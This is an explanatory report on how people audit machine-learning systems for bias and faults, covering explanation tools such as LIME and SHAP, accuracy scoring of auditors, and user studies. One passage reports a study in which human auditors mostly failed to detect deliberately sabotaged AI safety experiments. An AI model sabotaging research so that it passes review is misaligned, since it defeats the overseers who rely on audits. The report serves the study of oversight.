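# Humans as Model Auditors: How People Inspect Machine-Learning Systems and How Well Their Tools Help

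## What human model auditors do and how their accuracy is measured

A model auditor is a person who inspects a machine-learning system and judges whether it is accurate, fair and safe enough to use. The system might score loan applicants, match job seekers with vacancies or answer questions. It learns its behaviour from patterns in training data, and for most modern systems nobody can work out that behaviour by reading the full program. So auditors compare the system's decisions across groups of people, test it with their own inputs, and use software that generates possible explanations for its decisions.

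Algorithm auditing is a young practice. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to a proposal by Sandvig and colleagues for detecting discrimination on online platforms. Researchers now use it for almost any independent assessment of an automated system. Journalists, academics and campaigners carried out the early audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scores, and some of these audits led operators to change their systems. Lawmakers then took up the idea, and New York City now requires bias audits of hiring software. These efforts assume that a person with decent tools can tell a faulty model from a sound one, and experiments can test that assumption.

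### Who audits, and what they have to decide

Some auditors work for the company whose model they inspect. They may be data scientists or a team separate from the engineers who built the product. Ojewale and colleagues point out that these internal auditors get better access and more cooperation than outsiders, but that their audits can also produce false assurance, which critics call "audit washing". External auditors include regulators, reporters, university researchers, lawyers and civil-society groups. They are freer to publish unfavorable findings but can usually inspect much less.

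Other auditors have no technical training but know the setting in which a system is used. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave a fairness dashboard to 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard described a system that suggests vacancies to candidates, and the researchers had built biases by age, gender and language fluency into its data so that they could check the answers. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they chose. In Zhao, Ryan and colleagues (2026), *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, the auditors are educators in Hawai'i, where public schools must integrate Hawaiian language and culture into their teaching. A data scientist elsewhere could easily miss a classroom chatbot's misrepresentation of that culture.

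An audit ends in a decision to deploy the model, reject it, repair it, or investigate further. A suspicion is enough to justify more tests, but rejecting a model takes stronger evidence because the auditor has to defend the decision to the people who built it. *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools* (Lenders and Calders, 2023), a review of software for bias audits, notes that there is no general rule for when a model passes. Aequitas, one of the tools it describes, labels each group "passed" or "failed", but the user first sets how large a disparity to tolerate, and changing that setting can move the same model from failing to passing.

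Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) explains. The rule applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of such models and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. In the words of NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits will confirm that companies comply "with their own standards", meaning the safety frameworks they publish. An auditor could therefore correctly find that a developer complies with a weak framework, without establishing that its model is safe.

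### One audit, from question to verdict

A small loan model makes it easier to separate what the tools contribute to an audit from what the person does. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on US census records of 48,842 people. It predicts an applicant's income from age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex, then uses the prediction to recommend granting or refusing a loan. They wanted a biased model to show to survey participants, so they left out any fairness constraint. Nobody proposed using it for real loans, but they published enough detail to follow an audit through.

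Suppose the auditor asks whether the model treats women worse than men and, if it does, whether a lender could still use it. On a test set, the model approved 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women. A fairness tool can divide the women's rate by the men's, which gives about 0.06. Verheyden and colleagues mention that people commonly flag a ratio below 0.8 as discrimination. The ratio doesn't show why the gap exists. Women in the records might work fewer hours or hold different jobs, and a model that never saw anyone's sex could produce a gap from those facts alone. The auditor can also look at the training data, in which 31% of men and 11% of women are granted loans, a ratio of roughly 0.35. Comparing the whole dataset with a test set is rough, but it suggests that the model has made an existing imbalance much larger.

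Next, Kaufman and colleagues searched the records for a matched pair of a man and a woman with the same age, education, occupation and hours for whom the model gave different answers. Because the model has only five inputs and the other four are identical, sex must account for the difference. With five hundred inputs, an auditor would hardly ever find so clean a pair. The pair doesn't show how often sex changes the model's answer, because the researchers searched for exactly such a case. To measure that, the auditor would have to switch the recorded sex of every applicant and count how many decisions change.

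The auditor might then open an explanation tool. SHAP, one of the most widely used, starts from a base value and adds or subtracts a contribution for each input to reach the model's predicted probability. LIME fits a simple model to small variations on one applicant and reports a weight for each input. With either tool, the auditor sees a coloured bar next to the word "sex", with a length and a direction, for one applicant. To conclude that the model discriminates, the auditor has to assume that the bar describes the model faithfully and that the results for other applicants would be similar. The auditor also has to judge that sex is not a proper ground for refusing a loan, which attribution scores cannot establish.

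On this evidence, an auditor would refuse to deploy the model as it stands, but it could be repaired. Kaufman and colleagues trained a replacement under a constraint that kept approval rates close to equal across sex and age. Its accuracy was 0.790, compared with 0.814 for the original, which means 24 more wrong predictions per 1,000 applicants. The constraint may not explain the whole loss, because the replacement was also a different type of model. "Accuracy" here also means agreement with records that themselves favour men. Whether a lender should accept lower accuracy for more equal approval rates depends on the judgement of the auditor and the lender, and on the law.

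The original model also had an age gap. It approved 27% of applicants over 37 and 5.4% of those under 37. An auditor who asked only about sex, and had the developer fix only that, could have signed off on a model that still had the age gap.

### The tools, and what auditors still lack

Auditors use four broad families of tools. Readable models, such as a short list of rules or a points-based scorecard, are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, but they may miss complicated patterns that other models catch. Post hoc explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME describe a model that nobody can read directly, covering either one decision or its overall behaviour. Fairness metrics measure whether decisions or errors differ between groups, or whether similar people get similar treatment. Researchers have proposed more than fifty of these metrics, and many of them cannot all be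 satisfied at once. Automated investigators, the newest family, are AI systems that examine a model and write a report for a person to check. Researchers often test them in auditing games, in which some of the models contain a deliberately planted fault.

Ojewale and colleagues collected 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners at companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and non-profits. They counted checklists and statements of principle as tools, as well as software, and sorted them all by the stage of an audit each supports.

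| Stage of the audit | What the tools help with | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Choosing which systems and which harms to investigate | 43 |
| Standards | Setting principles, checklists and documentation to audit against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Controlled access to a model or its data, on the operator's terms | 12 |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence independently, for example by scraping websites | 42 |
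| Performance analysis | Measuring accuracy and fairness, explaining outputs | 116 |
| Audit communication | Presenting results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organising a response to the harms an audit finds | 13 |

The counts add up to more than 390, so some tools evidently belong to more than one stage. Most of the tools are in two rows. An auditor can choose among scores of principle statements and dozens of accuracy tests, but will find almost nothing for telling the public what the tests found. The pattern seems to have lasted. A 2025 workshop talk, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, counted over 400 tools in the collection and described the same neglect of harms discovery, communication and advocacy.

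The practitioners complained most about access. Companies decide who may query their models and on what terms, and they often want to know a study's purpose in advance. One civil-society auditor wished for a way to force companies to hand over data, and suspected that the people who get access are those willing to say something nice. Collecting data without permission is also risky. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising system with data that volunteers had donated. Not everyone interviewed wanted more inside access. One journalist called it a possible trap, since the company controls what a visitor sees, and preferred to study outputs because they are what affect people's lives.

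The data auditors obtain can still be unsuitable for the audit. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to join them. Lenders and Calders add that auditors often have no record of race or gender, which they need for the first step of the loan audit, comparing approval rates.

SHAP was the most popular performance-analysis tool on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and official guidance often recommends similar tools. But an auditor at a start-up was not convinced that some of the methods in use were valid at all. A tool's popularity does not show whether people catch more faults with it than without it.

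### Scoring an auditor

To find out whether auditors catch faults, researchers need models whose condition they already know. They usually plant a fault in some models, leave the others sound, and ask people to say which are which. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats spotting bad behaviour as a signal detection task, the approach psychologists use to study how well people notice a faint tone against noise. The auditor looks for cues and decides whether they amount to a fault, and can either miss a real fault or report one that isn't there.

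An auditor's hit rate is the share of faulty models they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound models they flag. Both rates are needed to judge accuracy, because an auditor could get a perfect hit rate by flagging every model, or a false-alarm rate of zero by flagging none, without inspecting any of them.

Most auditors fall somewhere in between, and both numbers rise as they become more suspicious. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had people rate, from 0 to 100%, how likely it was that a researcher had deliberately sabotaged an experiment. (They were auditing research records rather than models, but the scoring is the same.) With a threshold of 54% for flagging an experiment, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged experiments and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. With a threshold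 of 30%, they caught 82% but wrongly flagged 73% of the honest ones, so reporting only the 82% would make them seem more accurate than they were.

Researchers therefore like AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold for calling a model faulty. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty model gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Suppose an auditor gives three faulty models suspicion ratings of 80, 60 and 30, and three sound ones 70, 40 and 20. The faulty model rated 80 is rated higher than all three sound ones, the one rated 60 higher than two, and the one rated 30 higher than one. That is six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The auditors in the sabotage experiment reached 0.59,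 too close to 0.5 for Shenoy and colleagues to rule out chance.

Experiments also differ in what they count as success. An auditor can flag a faulty model for the wrong reason and still be counted as correct, so some researchers require auditors to identify the fault itself. When Shenoy and colleagues did this, auditors fully identified the particular act of sabotage only 17% of the time. Verheyden and colleagues were similarly strict and did not count "gender" as a correct answer when the disadvantaged group was women. Two studies of much the same skill can therefore report very different success rates if one requires auditors only to detect that something is wrong and the other requires them to say what it is.

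The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common faults are, which these figures don't measure. If 10 of 1,000 models are faulty, an auditor with a 60% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate will flag 6 of the faulty models and 198 of the 990 sound ones. Only 6 of those 204 flags, or about 3%, are correct.

The same auditor would look far better in a laboratory, where experimenters often make half of their models faulty. With 500 faulty and 500 sound models, the auditor would raise 300 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 75% of the flags would be correct. Shenoy and colleagues make this point about their own results, noting that if only 1% of experiments were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the flags raised at a 50% threshold would be correct.

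It therefore matters which of the two rates a tool improves. If a tool raised the imaginary auditor's hit rate from 60% to 100%, the share of correct flags would rise from 3% to about 5%. If it left the hit rate at 60% but cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 2%, the share would rise to about 23%. When faults are rare, false alarms are the main reason so few flags are correct, so an experiment that reports only how many faults people found omits the more important number.

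A flag that is right only 3% of the time can still be useful if it leads to a second look rather than a rejection. The auditor's approval also provides some information, since 4 of the 796 approved models are faulty, which is about half the rate before the audit. Real base rates are mostly unknown and surely vary with the type of fault. A model trained on lopsided lending records probably has some bias, whereas deliberate sabotage may be very uncommon. An auditor looking for sabotage should therefore expect a far larger share of flags to be wrong.

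### Trust and satisfaction are different measurements

Many studies of explanation tools ask people how much they trust the model, how well they feel they understand it, or whether they liked the display, but never compute a hit rate. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and sorted what they measured into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of person and machine. Explanations tended to improve people's sense that they understood a model, but the effects on trust and on results in tests of understanding were mixed.

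Higher trust in a model is good only if the model deserves it. Kaufman and colleagues later showed that trust can be only loosely related to a model's quality, using the loan model and more than 800 participants, most of them not experts. Replacing the biased model with the repaired one raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. But when they kept a biased model the same and changed only the display, trust was about 0.2 standard deviations higher with a version that had added detail and clutter than with a simplified one, nearly half the effect of the repair. Participants also trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan, which is a poor basis for auditing it.

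Distrust is also a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Some participants called even the repaired model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. In an audit, those answers would count as false alarms, even if the suspicion was reasonable.

Feeling that one understands a tool is similarly weak evidence of understanding it. Verheyden and colleagues tested 70 participants on their understanding of the fairness metrics and asked them how well they thought they understood them. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and neither score predicted who would name the right disadvantaged group. Participants who already knew about fairness metrics were more confident that they understood the dashboard (a correlation of 0.51), but familiarity was only weakly correlated with test scores (0.20), and that correlation could have been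 due to chance.

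## The case for explanations as a way to find faults

A model can do well on test data for reasons that won't hold once people start using it. Developers usually collect one dataset, train the model on part of it and test it on the rest. Any quirk in the dataset turns up in both parts, so a model that relies on the quirk scores well. Supporters of explanation tools therefore argue that an auditor should look at what the model relies on, as well as how often it is right. Someone who knows the subject may see at once that what the model relies on makes no sense.

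*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained on old online discussion posts to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Deleting the message headers didn't fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters. Neither the header words nor the names would help it classify posts from other sources.

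A second example in the paper is a medical dataset in which a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome to be predicted. The correlation also held in the test data, so a model that used the ID would have scored higher on an accuracy test. An auditor could read the predictions for days without seeing anything wrong, but would probably notice the problem if an explanation listed "patient ID" near the top.

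Other tests can't easily replace the explanation here. An auditor could measure accuracy separately on posts with and without the word "Posting", but only after thinking of that word. An explanation can reveal a suspicious feature that nobody had proposed, although experiments must test whether auditors then notice an unfamiliar spurious signal. An explanation also suggests a repair, such as removing the ID column, and can justify choosing the less accurate of two models. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an article recommender whose developer might accept lower accuracy to avoid a model that relies on signs of clickbait.

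An explanation can help an auditor find faults only if it describes the model correctly, in terms the auditor understands, and the auditor knows enough to notice when the model relies on something odd. Whether the description is correct depends on how the tools work.

### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is model-agnostic because it only sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, so an auditor can use it without seeing the model's code. It is local because it describes the model's behaviour around one input. A simple formula can be a decent approximation there, even though the classifier as a whole may be far too complicated for one.

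To explain the prediction for one post in the religion example, LIME first describes the post in terms a person can read, which for text means a list of the words it contains. It then makes thousands of copies with words deleted at random, runs each through the classifier and records the predicted probability of "atheism". A copy at distance D from the original gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is, so closer copies count for more. The weight is about 0.37 at distance σ and about 0.02 at twice that distance.

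Next, LIME fits a linear formula to the copies. The formula gives each word a number and adds up the numbers of the words that are present. LIME picks the numbers that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (weight of the copy) × (classifier's output − formula's output)²

It also limits how many words can have a nonzero number, perhaps to ten, because nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds of entries. The auditor sees these words and their numbers. If the number for "Posting" is 0.2, then deleting it from this post, or from one very like it, should lower the predicted probability of atheism by roughly 0.2. For a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches and greys them out instead of deleting words.

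Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that this method can fail. If the model's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear formula will describe it well. The chosen vocabulary may also be too limited to express what the model is responding to. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches won't reveal that the colour of the whole image is responsible. An auditor can use the altered copies to check an explanation's fidelity, meaning how often the simple formula predicts the same output as the model. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method fairly robust to random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. An auditor can easily check whether sampling changes an explanation by running LIME again on the same input and comparing the results.

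An auditor has to judge a whole model, but each explanation covers only one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure that picks a small set of representative predictions whose explanations don't repeat each other. The auditor reads these explanations and generalises from them to the whole model.

### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP also gives each feature a score for its contribution to one output, so both tools are feature attribution methods. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output.

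Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 0.30 with neither, 0.50 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.80 with both. A's share of the credit for the rise from 0.30 to 0.80 depends on which feature is added first, so the method calculates it for both orders and takes the average.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
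| B first, then A | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two scores add up to 0.50, which is the whole change. On their own, A adds 0.20 and B adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them.

An auditor can't tell from the scores alone that the two features interact. A model in which A always added 0.30 and B always added 0.20 would have the same explanation. Removing A lowers the output by 0.40, from 0.80 to 0.40, so an auditor who took A's score of 0.30 as the size of that drop would be wrong.

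With more features, the score for feature i is a weighted average over every subset S of the other features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, |S| is the number in the subset S, and f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the two-feature example, it equals one half for each subset.

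Most models can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP has to define "knows only the features in S". Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output over people who share the known values. That average is hard to compute, so a common shortcut is to fill in the unknown features from other people's records as if the features were independent. The model may then score people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old surgeon. The number of subsets is also a problem. The loan model's five inputs form 32 subsets, but 30 inputs form more than a billion, so the software works from a sample.

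Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. They wanted scores that add up to the model's actual output, are zero for absent features, and never fall when a model changes so that a feature contributes more. Among methods that explain an output by adding up scores, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME's usual settings don't, because its designers chose the weights for the altered copies by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make a LIME-style regression produce Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. The theorem is a good reason to prefer one way of dividing credit over another, but it doesn't show whether people read the resulting plots correctly. Critics who think explanation tools make auditors overconfident mainly complain that people misread them.

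### Models that need no separate explanation

Some auditors would rather avoid the approximation altogether. As Lundberg and Lee put it, a simple model is its own best explanation. Additive models are a popular compromise between a plain linear formula and a model nobody can read. For the loan example, one might have the form

score = base + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(occupation) + f₄(hours) + f₅(sex)

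where each f can be a curve of any shape. The developer can draw five graphs, one per feature, and together with the base value they are the entire model. An auditor who wants to know how it treats sex looks at the fifth graph and reads off the difference between men and women, which is the same for every applicant. If the age curve dropped suddenly at 60, the auditor would see that too, without having to pick a 61-year-old applicant and ask for an explanation.

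This type of model can't represent the two-feature example above. If A adds 0.20 and B adds 0.10, it has to output 0.60 when both are present, but the true figure was 0.80. Developers can add terms for particular pairs of features, but each term adds another graph to read. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that an additive model with hundreds of important features may not be interpretable in practice, even though every part of it can be inspected. And a clear graph for occupation doesn't show whether occupation is a proxy feature, one so closely correlated with sex that the model can discriminate through it.

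### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known test of LIME with people used an image classifier that told wolves from huskies. Singh, one of LIME's inventors, presents it in the slides *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*. The classifier labels a series of photographs with only one mistake, and the audience has to decide whether to adopt it. Many people would on that evidence. The explanations then show that the classifier was telling the animals apart by the snow in the photographs.

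Ribeiro and colleagues asked students whether they trusted the classifier before and after seeing explanations of its predictions. They concluded that explanations help people know when and why they should not trust a model, which is this view's central claim. The classifier looked accurate, but the explanation highlighted the snow in the background, and people could recognize without special training that snow is not part of a wolf.

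The experiment couldn't measure false alarms, though. Its only classifier was a bad one, so any loss of trust counted as a success.

Two other experiments in the same paper are harder to succeed in by simply distrusting every model. In one, non-experts using LIME were able to pick which of two classifiers would do better on new data. In the other, non-experts used the explanations to change which features the faulty discussion-post classifier used, which made it much better.

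### Whether explanations make bias visible

Later experiments mostly studied discrimination by race or sex instead of reliance on snow. Several measure how fair or biased a model seems to people, rather than whether people detect its faults.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 online workers predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The data came from Florida records used with COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. Half of the design used a model that was trained on the raw data and counted being African-American as a reason to predict reoffending. The other half used a model trained on data the researchers had processed to reduce this bias. The processing changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero means no effect, and accuracy stayed at about 67%.

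Each participant saw one of four types of explanation:

- Input influence: a list of all the features, with plus and minus signs for how strongly each one pushes the prediction.
- Demographic: the percentage of people in each category who reoffended, for example by race or age group.
- Sensitivity: a statement of which single changes would flip the prediction, such as a different race.
- Case-based: the number of identical people in the training data and how many of them reoffended.

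Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, how fairly the software made its predictions about six defendants. For two of the six, changing the person's race would have changed the prediction. Participants rated the raw model as less fair than the processed one, and the race-dependent predictions as much less fair than the others. They distinguished race-dependent cases from the rest significantly better with sensitivity explanations than with input-influence explanations. That makes sense, because a sensitivity explanation directly shows that the defendant's race decided the outcome.

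The effect depended on what people already believed. About a third of the participants thought it was fair to use race in predicting crime, or were neutral about it, and they didn't rate the raw model as less fair than the processed one. They had the same information as everyone else but evidently saw no fault, so an auditor can learn from an explanation that a model uses race and still not know whether that is a defect. Dodge and colleagues also gave every participant some kind of explanation, so their results can rank the four types but can't show whether any of them is better than no explanation.

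*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), the source of the loan model, was a much larger study that compared popular tools directly. Each of its 438 participants, most of them not experts, saw one of six displays from five tools. Two came from SHAP: a waterfall plot, which stacks the features' contributions as a series of steps, and a force plot, which shows them in a single bar. ELI5 prints a coloured table of contributions. Anchors gives an if-then rule that nearly guarantees the prediction. Ceteris-paribus profiles plot how the output would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed fixed.

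Everyone saw the same seven scenarios, including the matched man and woman who got different answers. The researchers also gave the displays the same contribution values wherever they could, so the study compares ways of presenting an explanation more than ways of computing one. Its average scores were:

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
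| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The model was biased, so higher perceived bias is the better result. The two displays that leave people to work out each feature's effect scored lowest on both comprehension and perceived bias, and people trusted the model most when using them. Part of the comprehension gap may come from the questions, because one was about which feature had the most predictive power, which ceteris-paribus plots aren't designed to show.

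A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the display itself matters. Kaufman and colleagues added numbers to the ceteris-paribus plot to show the size and direction of each feature's effect. Although the model was the same, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. This is close to what supporters of explanations hope for, since people who understood a biased model better tended to see more bias in it and to trust it less.

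Perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations when the researchers replaced the biased model with the repaired one. If the scores followed a bell curve (they didn't quite), that would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.59 for telling the two models apart, where guessing gives 0.5. The explanations moved people in the right direction, but one non-expert's impression would be a poor basis for judging whether a model is biased.

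### Whether people can pick out the biased model

In *NOMATTERXAI*, Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2024) measured fault detection in text classifiers using alterfactuals, explanations that show a prediction stays the same however much one changes something irrelevant. An auditor would want gender to be irrelevant to a hate-speech filter. The researchers swapped all the gendered words in 500 comments and counted how often the classifier's decision stayed the same. They then summarized the result in one sentence, for instance that the decisions had stayed the same 1.8% of the time.

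Online workers read such a sentence for each of two classifiers and chose the less biased one. The three classifiers, with measured gender bias of 17.1%, 5.5% and 0.7%, made three pairs. After the researchers dropped careless responses from the 149 workers, participants did better than chance on every pair. The paper reports test statistics rather than percentages, but if each person gave one answer, the statistics imply that roughly 64%, 72% and 90% chose correctly. People did worst on the pair with the largest difference in bias and best on the pair with the smallest, which is the opposite of what you would expect if they were responding to the amount of bias.

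A more basic reservation is that the sentence already reported the result of a bias test. Participants only had to work out that a higher percentage meant less bias, and on one pair about a third still got it wrong. The study shows that people can often use a plainly stated test result, but not that they can spot bias in a set of feature scores.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, come closer to that question, mostly by automatic means and also using hate-speech detection. They measured how much the predicted probability for each comment changed when they replaced words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white". This gave them a measure of unfairness for each prediction. They then computed 16 variants of feature attribution and checked whether high scores on the group words went along with high unfairness.

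Some methods did well. On BERT, an older language model, the best was occlusion, which deletes a word and records how much the output changes in either direction. It had a correlation of 0.66 with unfairness towards racial groups, compared with 0.21 for Kernel SHAP. On Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot-style model, the best methods reached 0.32, while Kernel SHAP had almost no correlation (0.02). An auditor who picks Kernel SHAP, the most familiar tool, could therefore miss bias that a cruder one would show. How faithfully a method described the model's predictions in general had no clear connection with how well it found bias, so choosing methods by faithfulness did not help either.

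Explanations were less useful for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues ranked several versions of each model by how heavily they appeared from the explanations to rely on group words, then compared the rankings with how unfair each version was on new data. No explanation method consistently did as well as swapping the words in a few hundred examples and measuring the change. Wang and colleagues suspect that training a model to be fairer also changes how its attribution scores behave, so scores from different models aren't comparable. The workers in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment did pick the fairer model, but the sentences they read described the results of this kind of swap.

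Wang and colleagues also ran a study with six annotators and 48 comments about race. The annotators looked at explanations and rated, from 1 to 5, how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and the measured unfairness was 0.43 with the best method, 0.25 with Kernel SHAP, and slightly below zero with the worst method. The explanations people found easiest to interpret gave a correlation of only 0.12. Six annotators are too few for firm conclusions, and none of them rated bias without an explanation for comparison. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that people can find biased predictions from word scores, and that their success depends heavily on the method.

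### Whether explanations change decisions

An auditor's impression matters only if it leads to better decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts in the United States to grant or deny parole to candidates shown with photographs and criminal records. The researchers rebalanced the records so that Black and white candidates, and men and women, had the same histories and rates of reoffending. Participants decided alone, with an AI system's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the system was against an ethnic group and which features were responsible.

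The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations. They set the recommendations to be right half the time and used random numbers to create the bias in the charts. This let them control what participants saw, but nobody could have used the charts to find a real fault, because there was no model behind them.

Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions, but the fairness measures improved. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when deciding alone to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with both recommendations and charts. The gap between men and women fell almost as much.

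However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. Gaps of this kind shrink as the number of decisions grows, just as 32 coin tosses usually come out closer to half heads than 8 do. An unbiased judge who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but the chance gaps are so close to the reported ones that it is hard to attribute much of the improvement to the charts.

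They also found that participants' average share of correct parole denials rose from 45% to 63%. The same problem may affect this result. Half the candidates had reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time overall must be right in more than half of their combined denials. The 45% average probably comes from participants who denied parole so rarely that one or two mistakes brought their share near zero.

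Participants correctly read the amount of bias in a chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They also found the system with charts harder to use than either alternative. If random charts did make people fairer, it was most likely by reminding them to think about bias, and a printed warning might have worked as well. Testing whether explanations themselves improve decisions would require a real model with a known fault and the same number of decisions in every condition.

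## The case that explanation tools make auditors overconfident

Most of the experiments that favour explanations measure whether they move people's opinion of a model in the right direction. Critics worry that people stop doing their own checks once they have an explanation. An auditor who would otherwise have to think of tests, write code and look at the data can get a finished chart within seconds from software that many colleagues use, and may treat the chart as a check that somebody has already made.

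The mild version of this criticism is that tools help less than their users believe. The stronger version is that a tool can make auditors less accurate than they would be without it. Testing the stronger version requires a comparison group that works without the tool.

### Faults in plain view

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. The researchers built those problems into an exercise with census data, in which a model predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists examined the data and the model. Six used an additive model with its own graphs, and five used SHAP plots of a different model. All eleven had a tutorial and a notebook for exploring the data, and the questions they answered pointed them to the features with these problems.

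| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work on current data | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, under two names | 3 |
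| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into 30-hour bands | 3 |
| Too few cases for debugging | Asked for improvements based on explanations of 20 errors | 8 |

The two problems that most participants noticed hardly require a plot to find. Anyone with experience of data would doubt a model trained on 1994 incomes, or a repair based on 20 cases. The other four problems were in the data itself. Participants noticed them in 11 of 44 chances, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Yet on average they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

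The false ages produced a sharp spike at 38 in the plots. One participant saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran statistical tests on the data, found that the results matched SHAP's for age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the fault was in the data, so the tests were bound to match the model. The explanation was also correct, because the model had learned to associate being 38 with a high income, but the participants needed to ask why it had learned that.

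Some participants also trusted the tools partly for their reputation. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another said they did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same data and models. About half saw the real plots. The others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. People who saw the rearranged plots had less confidence in the model, which suggests they paid some attention to the content. But they were not significantly less confident that the explanations were reasonable, or less willing to deploy the model. Since the researchers had changed only the plots, people should have lost confidence in the explanations rather than the model.

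Across the survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready to deploy, 14% were neutral and 18% rated it as unready. One participant who was shown rearranged plots combined education, a private-sector job, marriage and being white into a story about high income that "makes actual sense".

When the researchers asked participants what the score axis meant, 5.6% described it accurately for plots of a single prediction, and 1.9% for plots of the whole model. About half didn't understand it at all, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or for the true answers in the data.

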